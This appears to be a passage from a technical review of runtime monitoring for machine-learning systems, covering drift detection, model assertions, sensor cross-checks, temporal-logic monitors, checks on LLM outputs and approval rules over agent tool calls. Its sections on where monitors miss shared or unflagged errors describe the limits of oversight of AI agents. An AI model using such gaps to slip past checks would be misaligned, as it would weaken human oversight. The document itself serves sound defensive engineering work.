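Developers can find out in advance which changes would do the most damage. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) fitted equations to a survey about mental health in technology workplaces to describe how each answer depends on others. They then multiplied chosen coefficients by (1 + δ), so that δ = −0.35 weakens a relationship by 35%, and generated new data from the altered equations. A classifier's precision fell on the simulated data, but standard input monitors raised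 no alarm. Increasing the change step by step let them find the classifier's breaking point, the smallest change that pushes its performance below an acceptable level. The method assumes that the equations describe the real causes, that the relationships are linear and that there are no unmeasured common causes. If these assumptions don't hold, the breaking point may be wrong.

Shifts in the inputs can also lower a model's performance without any sign of concept drift. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the performance of every fraud-detection model fell steadily over four successive periods as the inputs shifted. A test found no significant change in how the inputs related to fraud, though it could have missed a small one.

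### Evidence from hospitals

The COVID-19 pandemic abruptly changed which patients hospitals saw, making it a natural test of drift monitors. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario from 2016 to 2020. A model estimated which of 14 conditions each X-ray showed. The drift monitor compressed each image into 512 numbers, appended the model's 14 outputs, and tested whether 500 recent images differed as a group from 500 earlier ones.

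The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, but the model's AUROC barely changed. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random case with a condition above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor guide to drift. Their result also implies that detecting drift was not a reliable way to tell whether performance had fallen, at least as they measured performance. However, COVID-19 was not among the 14 conditions, and the answers treated as correct came from software that read radiologists' reports, which the pandemic may also have affected.

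They argue that a drift alert is still useful as a prompt to re-evaluate the model, and illustrate this with a hospital whose mix of patients reverses. Suppose the hospital measures accuracy each month on 90 men and 10 women, a mix that used to match its patients, and the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women. The sample gives an error rate of 9.2%, and still does if nine in ten patients are now women and the true rate is 18.8%. A drift alert could prompt the hospital to correct its sample.

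The monitor was much better at detecting some changes than others. Kore and colleagues artificially altered the mix of patients, using 4,000 images in each group. The monitor detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed an extra 30% for patients over 65 and an extra 40% for men. With 500 images, it never detected the extra men. A small hospital could need months to take 4,000 X-rays, and an alert that late would be of limited use.

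Another option is to check only the model's outputs for drift, because they don't change when the data shifts in ways the model ignores. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, did this with a model that predicted deaths in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. An upgrade to the blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, produced no detectable shift. Changes in how often a hospital ran two other blood tests did produce one, and the model became less accurate for several groups of patients, with its AUROC falling by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases. The monitor also detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but not over the pandemic period as a whole.

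Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated directly that a monitor can detect a real change that has no effect on the model's answers. They took two chest X-ray classifiers whose last layer calculates its outputs, z, from 1,024 internal numbers, h:

z = Wh + b

The model's 18 outputs are Wh + b, where h is its 1,024 internal numbers and W and b are weights from training. Adding a change δ to h leaves the outputs the same if Wδ = 0, and many such changes exist because there are far more internal numbers than outputs. Badea and colleagues made six of them. A drift monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while a drift monitor on five of the outputs never did.

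They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as by changing the brightness, blur or rotation. Across the two classifiers, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Shifts in the outputs better predicted increases in the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, but a measure of internal change best predicted losses in AUROC. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of loss matters before choosing what to monitor. Both classifiers performed worse than the study's plan required, but two better ones later gave the same result for changes that did not affect the outputs.

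### Data-quality alerts at Meta

A company with tens of thousands of features has to distinguish harmful changes in them from harmless ones every day. Meta retrains its models every few hours or days on the latest data. If the sound fails in a new version of the Facebook app, that day's audio features are wrong, and the next model learns from them. When engineers restore the sound, performance suffers again because the model has adapted to the broken data. Meta tests each new model on held-back data before using the model, but that data usually has the same fault.

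*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's attempts to catch these faults before retraining. The company already had schema checks, but they did not reliably pick out the faults that harmed its models. Engineers also tried an alert for any feature whose share of non-missing values fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that they silenced it and eventually abandoned the method. Some feature was nearly always broken, usually without consequence, and a single fault could set off alerts for many related features. Weekends and holidays also changed users' behaviour in ways that looked like faults.

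Shankar and colleagues built a replacement called GATE, which groups features whose values tend to change together. Each day it computes six statistics for every feature, including the mean and the share of non-missing values, and measures how far each statistic lies from its recent values. It averages these distances within each group and compares the averages with those from the most similar normal days in the past. Averaging keeps an odd value in one feature from having much effect, so faults that affect a whole group stand out.

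GATE was tested on two Instagram systems that predict which posts users will click on. Each had more than 20,000 features and about a month of data from the summer of 2022. A day counted as a failure if the model's predictions became markedly worse or poorly calibrated, or if clicks fell sharply, which can also have causes unrelated to the model. At 90% recall, GATE's precision averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The ratio averaged 2.9 for the first system and 1.3 for the second, where failures were more common. These ratios are uncertain because the first system had only about five to ten failures in the month, depending on how severe a failure had to be to count.

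GATE also helped with diagnosis. In one case, engineers had spent several days trying to explain a drop in performance. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one abnormal statistic. Many features in GATE's most abnormal group had names related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

### Operating conditions for vehicles and aircraft

A self-driving car may have only seconds to react to an unfamiliar scene, so it cannot wait for a thousand inputs before testing for drift, as a lender can with applications. Engineers therefore specify the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as road types, speeds and weather, which are called its operational design domain. For example, UN Regulation 157 allows automated lane keeping only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its original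 version also limited the speed to 60 km/h. A car can check these conditions with a map and a speedometer, so the check still works when the neural network that interprets the camera images is wrong.

Such limits matter more for learned components than for conventional ones because, as Delseny and colleagues point out, data essentially determine what a learned component does. An engineer can read a conventional program to see how it handles heavy snow, but has little evidence of what a network will do in snow if its training and test data contain none.

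Aircraft already fly within certified limits on speed, altitude and weight. A network that locates the runway in camera images could have its own limits, such as daylight, visibility above five kilometres and an approach angle between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees. The aircraft's clock, weather reports and navigation system could supply the current values. If any value fell outside its limits, the aircraft could ignore the network and rely on its other instruments.

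A check on operating conditions also has to leave enough time for a response. Under Regulation 157, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in that time. The car should therefore warn the driver well before the motorway ends, which requires it to forecast the conditions ahead as well as measure the present ones.

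Written limits usually treat each condition separately, but a combination of conditions may cause trouble. Rain and a low sun might each be within their limits, but a wet road reflecting the sun could produce glare unlike anything in the training data. Five conditions with four levels each have 1,024 combinations, and developers are unlikely to have tested them all. A car can also be within every limit when its network labels a pedestrian as a statue, as happened in Yang and Wang's driving simulator.

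## Assertions about model outputs

Some mistakes can be detected from a model's output alone. An object detector is a network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. If it reports a car in one video frame, no car in the next and the same car in the one after that, it has almost certainly made a mistake, because a real car wouldn't disappear and return so quickly. A developer can write a check for this pattern without knowing the correct answer for any frame.

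### Severity scores and the OMG library

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) named model assertions after the assertions in ordinary code. A model assertion is a function that takes a list of inputs and outputs from one or more models and returns a severity score. The score can be 0 or 1, or a count, such as the number of objects that flickered. A score of 0 is an abstention and does not mean that the output is right. The scores only have to rank cases by severity, so a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2.

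The Python library OMG keeps a list of assertions, runs them each time the model produces an output, and records any suspected errors. Developers can collect these records on a dashboard or have them trigger an action. An earlier Stanford DAWN post on the project, *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models*, gives the example of returning control to a human operator.

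The approach relies on models making the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. Kang and colleagues collected examples from model users, including a self-driving car company and a laboratory that studied bias in television news. Some assertions are based on knowledge of the physical world, such as that three vehicles should not occupy nearly the same space. Others change the input slightly and run the model again, since a detector should still find a car if it is painted a different colour.

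### Identifiers, attributes and a time window

Many assertions require outputs about the same thing to agree with each other. For these consistency assertions, the developer supplies two short functions and a number, and OMG generates the checks. For the flickering car, it works like this:

1. An identification function decides which outputs concern the same object. The detector does not know one car from another, so the function gives each new box a number and gives the same number to the overlapping boxes in later frames.
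2. An attributes function lists what should stay the same for each identifier. Here it returns the type of vehicle, so car 17 violates the assertion if it becomes a truck.
3. The developer sets a time window, T, of perhaps one second. By default, OMG allows each identifier to appear or disappear only once within the window.

A car that drives into view changes from absent to present once, which the assertion allows. If the detector finds car 17 in frames 1 to 4, loses it in frame 5 and finds it again in frame 6, the assertion raises an alarm because the car has disappeared and reappeared within a second.

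The same code can check a model that classifies heart rhythms from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. European cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. The developer uses the predicted rhythm as the identifier and therefore sets T to 30 seconds. If the label goes from normal to atrial fibrillation and back within 12 seconds, the assertion raises an alarm.

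An alarm shows that the outputs conflict, but not which of them is wrong. The detector may have missed a real car in frame 5, or it may have reported a nonexistent car in the other frames. A model that gives the same wrong rhythm label from beginning to end raises no alarm.

### High precision, unknown recall

Kang and colleagues tested six assertions on four tasks: analysing television news, finding vehicles in street video, finding vehicles for self-driving cars and classifying heart rhythms. The self-driving task combined a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. For each assertion, they picked 50 flagged cases at random and checked by hand whether the model had made a mistake.

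| Assertion | Raises an alarm when | Lines of code | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 39 | 100% |
| ECG | The rhythm label switches and returns within 30 seconds | 50 | 100% |
| Flicker | A vehicle disappears and soon returns | 60 | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle is present only briefly | 35 | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 28 | 100% |
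| Agree | The camera and LiDAR detectors disagree | 28 | 98% |

These are good results for so little code, and for most of the assertions, more than half of the lines counted are helper functions that several assertions could share. The false alarms from the flicker and appear assertions all occurred because the identification function lost track of a vehicle that the detector had handled correctly. However, a sample of 50 is small, and a perfect score is compatible with a true precision of 93%. The news footage also came from segments that the laboratory already knew were problematic, so precision might be lower on ordinary broadcasts.

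Assertions can find errors that the model makes confidently. Some of the errors that the video assertions found had higher confidence scores than 94% of all boxes, so a monitor for low confidence would have missed them. *TRIM* (2026) adds that when a detector misses an object, it may produce no candidate box, which leaves no score to check. The flicker assertion can still catch the miss if the detector finds the object just before and after.

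The precision test covered only flagged cases, so it does not measure recall. For example, the 50 flicker alarms cannot be used to count cars that the detector missed in every frame. Recall matters more than precision for a safety monitor, so *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports two measures that together cover the whole test set. Residual hazard is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the proportion of safe situations that it wrongly rejects.

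Kang and colleagues report the closest thing to a recall figure in an appendix. They paid a labelling company to label vehicles in 1,000 random frames of street video, then checked all 469 labels by hand and found 32 errors. An assertion that the same vehicle must have the same label in every frame caught four of the 32, or 12.5%. These were human errors and only one simple assertion was used, so recall on a model's errors could be quite different. But the result shows how a check whose alarms are nearly always right could still miss most errors.

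### Retraining on flagged cases

Developers can also use flagged cases as training data by having people label them and retraining the model on the corrected answers. If several assertions have raised alarms, the developers have to choose which cases to label first. Kang and colleagues propose a method that starts by sampling at random from all the assertions. In later rounds it mostly favours the assertions whose number of alarms fell furthest after the last retraining, and within each assertion it favours the more severe cases.

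On the street video, this method reached the target mean average precision of 62% with 40% fewer labels than choosing frames at random or by low confidence. Mean average precision, the standard score for object detectors, rises when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. Kang and colleagues ran each video trial only twice because labels were expensive.

OMG can also propose corrections, known as weak labels, without human help. If car 17 is missing from frame 5, a short function that the developer supplies can place a box there by averaging the car's positions in the neighbouring frames. Retraining on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion, raised the detector's mean average precision from 34.4 to 49.9. The original detector had learned from still photographs, so it probably had more to gain than usual from video. The rhythm classifier's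 accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

The selection method assumes that fewer alarms mean a more accurate model. That was reasonable in these tests, but a detector can also stop flickering by missing a car in every frame. After retraining on an assertion's alarms, developers need separately labelled data to confirm that the model has improved.

### Agreement between sensors and models

A self-driving car can compare what its camera and LiDAR detectors find. In the example code from Kang and colleagues, the severity score is the number of LiDAR boxes that no camera box overlaps. The score leaves out objects that only the camera found, so a developer would also want to count camera boxes that no LiDAR box overlaps. Kang and colleagues say that similar errors were involved in the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

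*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) analyzes which faults can be identified by comparing the outputs of different detectors. If two detectors disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the comparison has raised a false alarm, but a single comparison can't show which. Further comparisons can narrow this down. Suppose the camera disagrees with both the LiDAR and the radar, while the LiDAR and the radar agree. One fault in the camera would explain all three results, whereas blaming the other sensors requires two faults. One of the paper's algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that fits the results. In realistic scenarios in a driving simulator, the monitors detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident, and they typically ran in under five milliseconds.

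The explanation with the fewest faults can be wrong, because two detectors may make the same mistake. If both miss an obstacle, their outputs match and a test that compares them passes. Antonante and colleagues note that this can easily happen with classifiers trained on similar data.

Different sensors share many of their misses too. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on 187,544 labelled objects from real drives:

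| Found by | All objects | Pedestrians | Within 10 metres | Beyond 50 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 37.8% | 28.4% | 70.9% | 19.1% |
| Camera only | 8.6% | 13.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| LiDAR only | 22.4% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 18.8% |
| Neither | 31.2% | 37.1% | 5.2% | 58.3% |

Comparing the two detectors' outputs would reveal the 31.0% of objects that only one detector found, but not the 31.2% that neither found. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 21%. Distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect, which raises the share that both miss. The comparison works much better within ten metres, though an alarm at that distance leaves little time to brake. The exact shares depend on the pair of detectors. An object also counted as missed if a detector found it but placed its box badly.

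Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together when they answer the same true-or-false question:

shared error = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), both models are wrong 0.5% of the time, so comparing them exposes 90% of the better model's errors. At the other extreme, the better model errs only where the other one does, so both are wrong 5% of the time and the comparison exposes none of the better model's errors.

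Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on true and false claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. At that correlation, the two models in the example would share an error 2.1% of the time, and comparing their answers would expose 57% of the better model's errors.

One remedy is to pair models from different families. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing across families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate checker matters at least as much as choosing an unrelated one, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. On one set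 of multiple-choice results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random.

Asking a question twice in opposite forms can expose some errors that two models share, without any ground truth. For example, Gorbett and colleagues ask a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 such pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim as well. The check catches those six shared errors. It misses the other four because at least one model rejects the true claim and so does not contradict itself.

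A monitor can also check a model's output against a physical measurement instead of a second model, which may make the same errors. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) uses the position, size and heading that a network predicts for a vehicle to calculate the radar reflections it should produce, then measures how far these are from the reflections the radar received. This check can reject a predicted vehicle that isn't there or is in the wrong place, but it cannot reveal a vehicle the network missed, because it needs a prediction to start from.

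### Conditions in temporal logic

To write the vague rule "objects should not flicker" as a formula in temporal logic, one has to specify how long an object may vanish and how confident the detector must have been. Signal temporal logic, which Yang and Wang used for their pedestrian detector, suits a fixed set of measurements, but the number of objects in a video can change from frame to frame. Researchers have therefore extended such logics so that formulas can refer to every object in a frame and compare objects between frames.

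Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool that checks formulas of this kind while a system runs. Slightly simplified, one of them is:

∀id<sub>1</sub> ((P(id<sub>1</sub>) > 0.8 ∧ inside(id<sub>1</sub>)) ⇒ Previous ∃id<sub>2</sub> (id<sub>2</sub> = id<sub>1</sub> ∧ P(id<sub>2</sub>) > 0.7))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and P is the detector's confidence. The formula means that if the detector's confidence in any object in the current frame is above 0.8 and the object is well inside the edges of the image, then the previous frame must contain the same object with a confidence above 0.7. The edge condition prevents cars that have just driven into view from triggering an alarm.

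The condition checks whether objects in the current frame appeared in earlier ones, so if the detector loses a cyclist, the alarm comes only when the cyclist reappears. It also raises a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and it misses any pedestrian whom the detector never finds. A developer could fix the late alarm with a second formula that requires objects in the previous frame to persist, and might accept the other two problems.

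Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the tool in a driving simulator, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian. They measured its speed but not how many failures it caught. Checking the formula took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects in view and 540 microseconds with ten. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects a formula refers to at once. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a richer logic that is PSPACE-hard to monitor in general, so no efficient method for all its formulas is known.

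Other conditions are hard to write because no variable corresponds to them. For example, a robot's software has no ready-made measurement for "the gripper is holding the object", and training a detector for it adds another component that can fail. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer supply reference images instead. An existing vision network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar scenes generally have similar embeddings. The condition is then a limit on the distance between the current image's embedding and the nearest reference embedding.

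In one example, the references show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the condition is that the robot must not grasp it. The distances from the references in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth frame, where the gripper has closed on the object and the distance exceeds the limit of 0.409. In simulated tasks, monitors of this kind agreed closely with the true state of the scene. They depend on the network placing "held" and "not held" far enough apart, and on developers setting the limit from examples.

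In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate from images how close each of a fixed list of basic conditions is to being satisfied. Developers can then change the specification by combining these conditions into new formulas, without retraining the model. A single calibration gives a statistical guarantee for all of these formulas. The guarantee held in tests on real driving data from Waymo.

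### Learned observation assertions

Someone still has to set the thresholds in an assertion, such as 0.8 for high confidence or one second for too short an absence. Some of the same researchers found these thresholds hard to set when they used model assertions at a centre that develops self-driving cars. To address this, *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) introduces Fixy, a system that learns from existing labelled data which values are normal.

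To use Fixy, the user writes a function that calculates a feature, such as the volume of a box or the speed of an object between frames. Each feature in the evaluation took at most five lines of code. Fixy learns how likely each value is for each type of object, so a car moving at 300 miles an hour gets a lower likelihood than one moving at 30. It scores a track, the series of boxes for one object over time, by averaging the logarithms of these likelihoods. For example, a truck whose boxes have volume likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 and a speed likelihood of 0.21 gets a score of (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17.

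Fixy uses the scores to find model errors by looking for improbable tracks. It also finds objects that human labellers missed by looking for highly plausible tracks that a model detected but no person labelled. Detectors learn from these labels, and a driving dataset published by Lyft was missing labels for objects in 32 of 46 scenes.

When Fixy searched the Lyft data for missed objects, 69% of its ten highest-ranked candidates per scene were real errors. The figure for a hand-written consistency assertion was 32% with its alarms in random order and 39% with them sorted by the model's confidence. On the company's own data, the results were much closer, with 76% for Fixy and 71% for the sorted assertion. In one 15-second scene that experts had searched exhaustively, Fixy found 18 of the 24 missing objects (75% recall).

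Hand-written assertions already had high precision on model errors, so the team removed everything that three of them had flagged and ran Fixy on the rest. Of its top ten candidates per scene, 82% were real errors, some of which the detector had reported with confidence as high as 95%. In one, the boxes overlapped from frame to frame as the flicker assertion required, but their sizes and positions changed in an unlikely way. This suggests that developers should use both methods. However, Fixy was built to rank cases in batches for human auditors, so developers would still have to choose a threshold to use it for alerts in a moving car.

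### When a rule cannot interpret the output

Some recent driving models produce a sentence of reasoning along with a planned path, so a monitor can now check whether the two agree. If the model writes "change lane to the left" but its path stays in the lane, something is wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 such pairs from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia. It excluded 50 because the reasoning was unreliable, usually because it described something that was not in the scene. In 26 of the other 100, the path did not match the reasoning.

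The hand-written monitor used a dictionary of 200 phrases to turn the sentence into a list of manoeuvres, and limits on speed, acceleration and curvature to turn the path into another list. Its precision was only 41% and its recall 35%. When a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the sentence with the path's coordinates instead, precision rose to 55% and recall to 69%. Adding the path's position relative to the lane raised precision to 84% and recall to 81%.

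The path had to be measured relative to the lane because a correct path can look wrong when the road bends. In one case the model planned to "nudge left" around a rubbish bin, and its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. But the road curved right, and relative to the centre of the lane the car had moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as planned. A better choice of measurement helped all four of the language and decision models that Yu and colleagues tried as judges.

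Of the inconsistent plans, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones. Nine of the 100 plans were unsafe, and the best monitor flagged seven of these, along with 18 safe plans. In the other two, the path matched the sentence describing it, so even a perfect consistency check would have missed them. A monitor in a real car would also have to handle the unreliable reasoning that the researchers removed by hand, a third of their original sample.

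## Rules for language-model text and agent actions

An exact rule for free text can only test which characters the text contains, because free text lacks the fixed fields of an object detector's output, such as a label and coordinates, that an assertion can refer to directly. A rule that searches for the word "refund" flags "I'm sorry, we can't refund this" but misses the shop's agent announcing a refund with "We've sent the money back" or "You should see $40 on your card by Friday". A dictionary of 200 phrases was a poor way to interpret one sentence from a driving model, and a chatbot's replies vary far more.

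### What code can check in a text

That is enough for some properties. A short program can check:

- format (the output is valid JSON, a common layout for structured data)
- length (a summary has fewer than 100 words)
- required content (a film recommendation names the film's genre)
- forbidden content (a reply does not name an internal database)
- sources (each case that a reply cites is in the court's database)
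- numbers (the refund in a reply equals the refund in the shop's accounts).

The last two checks require a lookup outside the text, and text can pass them and still be wrong. A cited case may exist but not support the claim. A number may match the wrong record, such as when the agent gives the order price as the refund amount.

Elkoussy and Perez tested a general check of this kind in *AgentLTL* (2026). The check extracts every identifier, file path and number from an agent's answer and requires each one to appear in the output of a tool called during the run. They asked three models to locate particular functions and classes in 16 public Python projects, and gave them tools for listing and reading files. With an ordinary prompt, every answer from the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, failed the check, although half were correct. The correct answers apparently came from what the model had learned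 about the projects in training.

The check was therefore useless for detecting that model's wrong answers, but it did show that the model was answering without evidence, which matters more when its memory is poor. Across the three models, 52% of answers were correct for the most popular projects and 24% for the least popular. A refusal always passes the check because it contains nothing to look up. A false answer can also pass if it is about a file that the agent really opened.

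### Deriving checks from prompts

Developers have often already written down the failures they care about in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. For example, a developer who finds a model's film recommendations long-winded might add "not exceeding 100 words" to the prompt. The model may still ignore this instruction, so it is worth turning into a check.

Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) automated this step in *SPADE*. They began with the edit histories of 19 prompts from users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building software on language models. About 35% of the edits concerned structure, such as the output format, and 65% concerned content, such as phrases to include or avoid. Their system sends each edit to GPT-4, which suggests criteria in plain English and then writes a Python function for each criterion. Some functions do the whole check in code, while others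 ask a language model a yes-or-no question.

This can produce more than 50 checks from a few edits, and their false alarms add up. If an output has to pass 20 checks, and each one independently rejects 5% of good outputs, the set rejects 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. SPADE therefore judges the checks as a set. It looks for a small set that meets two conditions on outputs that a developer has labelled good or bad:

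recall ≥ α and false-alarm rate ≤ τ

In the tests, α was 60% and τ was 25%. SPADE also tries to drop only redundant checks. For example, a check that the output is a JSON list with at least two items makes a separate check for a JSON list unnecessary.

The tests covered nine prompts, with about 75 labelled outputs each. Discarding only the checks that individually exceeded the 25% limit left sets with an average false-alarm rate of 32%. SPADE reduced this to 10%, but average recall fell from almost 100% to 93%. Recall fell much further for a prompt that suggested outfits. Its 67 individually acceptable checks together rejected 88% of good outputs. SPADE kept 40 of them, which cut the false-alarm rate to 22% and recall from 97% to 62%. All of these figures come from the examples SPADE used to choose the checks, so performance on new outputs would probably be worse.

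People still need to read the generated code. To check the instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote functions that searched the output for phrases such as "unrelated". Off-topic output rarely contains such phrases, so the check would pass nearly every output.

*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), a larger collection, pairs 2,087 prompts that developers had shared on LangChain's public site with 12,623 criteria, about six per prompt. The developers wrote the prompts, but GPT-4o wrote the criteria from them in three rounds of drafting, adding and pruning. Vir and colleagues then reviewed the lists for 200 prompts and removed fewer than 0.2 criteria per list on average.

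They also give examples of good and bad criteria. For a prompt that summarises a financial table, "no more than five highlights" is good because the prompt asks for it and a program can count the highlights. "Specific and not overly broad" is bad because it is vague, and correct spelling is bad because it isn't specific to this task. They trained two small models on part of the collection, and these matched the criteria for unseen prompts about 21% better than GPT-4o. However, this mostly measures how well a model reproduces the collection's style of criteria, not whether the criteria would catch the failures that the developers later had.

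### Criteria drift

Prompts also leave out some of what developers want, because developers don't know everything they want until they see what the model produces. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found this when they built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write checks. EvalGen suggests criteria and generates several versions of a check for each one. The developer grades some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version for each criterion that best agrees with the grades.

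The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, choosing EvalGen's criteria themselves. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both had a false-alarm rate of 39%. On summaries of medical conversations, EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five, but both caught only a third of the bad outputs.

Nine developers with experience of language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people, organisations or other named things from each of 100 tweets. Most of the developers changed their criteria while grading, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two developers first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun,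 but later wanted to accept outputs that were mostly proper nouns. Another was unsure whether to accept "Nike" when the tweet had only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The study was small and the task was new to participants, so their criteria might have settled with more time. The researchers doubt this because participants changed their criteria in response to particular outputs. A new model or prompt would produce different outputs and might change the criteria again.

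A monitor specification that developers write before seeing any outputs is therefore a draft. They should grade a sample of outputs (one participant suggested at least 20) before fixing the definition of a failure, and again after any change of model. They should also record which version of a criterion produced each alert, because a fall in alerts could otherwise be due to either a better model or a looser definition. If developers relax a criterion from "all" to "most", they may be correcting it sensibly, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. The grades can't show which, so somebody should have to justify the change if the failure is serious.

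Drift is less of a problem for properties that are easy to define. The participants preferred to check format, counts and specific phrases with code, partly because they could read and correct it. They wanted a language model to judge vaguer qualities but found its judgments harder to trust.

### What a trace records

Agents are in one respect easier to monitor than chatbots, because they act through tool calls, which have fields that rules can check. An agent's final reply can hide many failures. Naveed and colleagues list loops, invalid arguments, half-finished tasks and correct answers reached through an unsafe action, all of which leave evidence in the trace.

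Elkoussy and Perez write each step of a trace as

c<sub>i</sub> = (n<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>, i)

where n is the name of the tool, a its arguments, r the result it returned and i the position of the step in the run. A sample log in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also includes messages. A customer asks for a refund on order 44119, the agent calls a tool on the file containing the refund policy, and it replies that the order is outside the 14-day window. From this log, a program could confirm that the agent consulted the policy before refusing. It could not confirm that the agent understood the policy.

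Different products record these fields under different names, so a rule written for one may not work with another. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has begun to define common field names for agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers calls to a model, still had the status "Development" in April 2026.

### A rule for large refunds

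A rule over tool calls has a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger is an event, such as an attempt to issue a refund. The condition is a test on the event and perhaps the earlier trace, and the response is what the software does if the condition holds.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a simple refund cap for a tool that may refund "$500 or less". The rule requires an amount below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. Testing the rule at $500 easily reveals this mismatch, which is easy to miss when reading it. Each rule in this system evaluates only the current request and its context, so it cannot search the trace for an earlier event.

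Suppose the shop wants the support lead to approve any refunds above $200 on one order. In the notation of AgentSpec, a rule language for agents, the rule might be:

```
rule @large_refund_needs_approval
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    refunds_on_order_exceed(200)
    !approved_for_this_order_and_total
enforce
    invoke_action(ask_support_lead)
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The developer writes the two conditions as short Python functions, and the rule takes effect only if both are true. The first adds the proposed refund to any that the agent has already issued on the order. On a sample trace, the rule would work like this:

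| Step | Event | Total on the order | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent tries to refund $150 for a coat on order 5812 | $150 | Allow |
| 2 | Agent tries to refund $110 for boots on order 5812 | $260 | Hold and ask the support lead |
| 3 | Support lead approves up to $260 on order 5812 | $150 | Record the approval |
| 4 | Agent tries the $110 refund again | $260 | Allow |
| 5 | Agent confuses two orders and tries to refund $260 on order 5821 | $260 | Hold and ask the support lead |

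The rule would have allowed the boots at step 2 if its first condition had checked only the current call, because $110 is below the limit. It would have allowed the mistake at step 5 if the second condition had accepted any approval. The approval also has to come from the support lead's own software, not the conversation, since a customer may be wrong about what an employee promised. AgentSpec's ready-made response of asking the user for permission would be the wrong choice here if the user is the customer.

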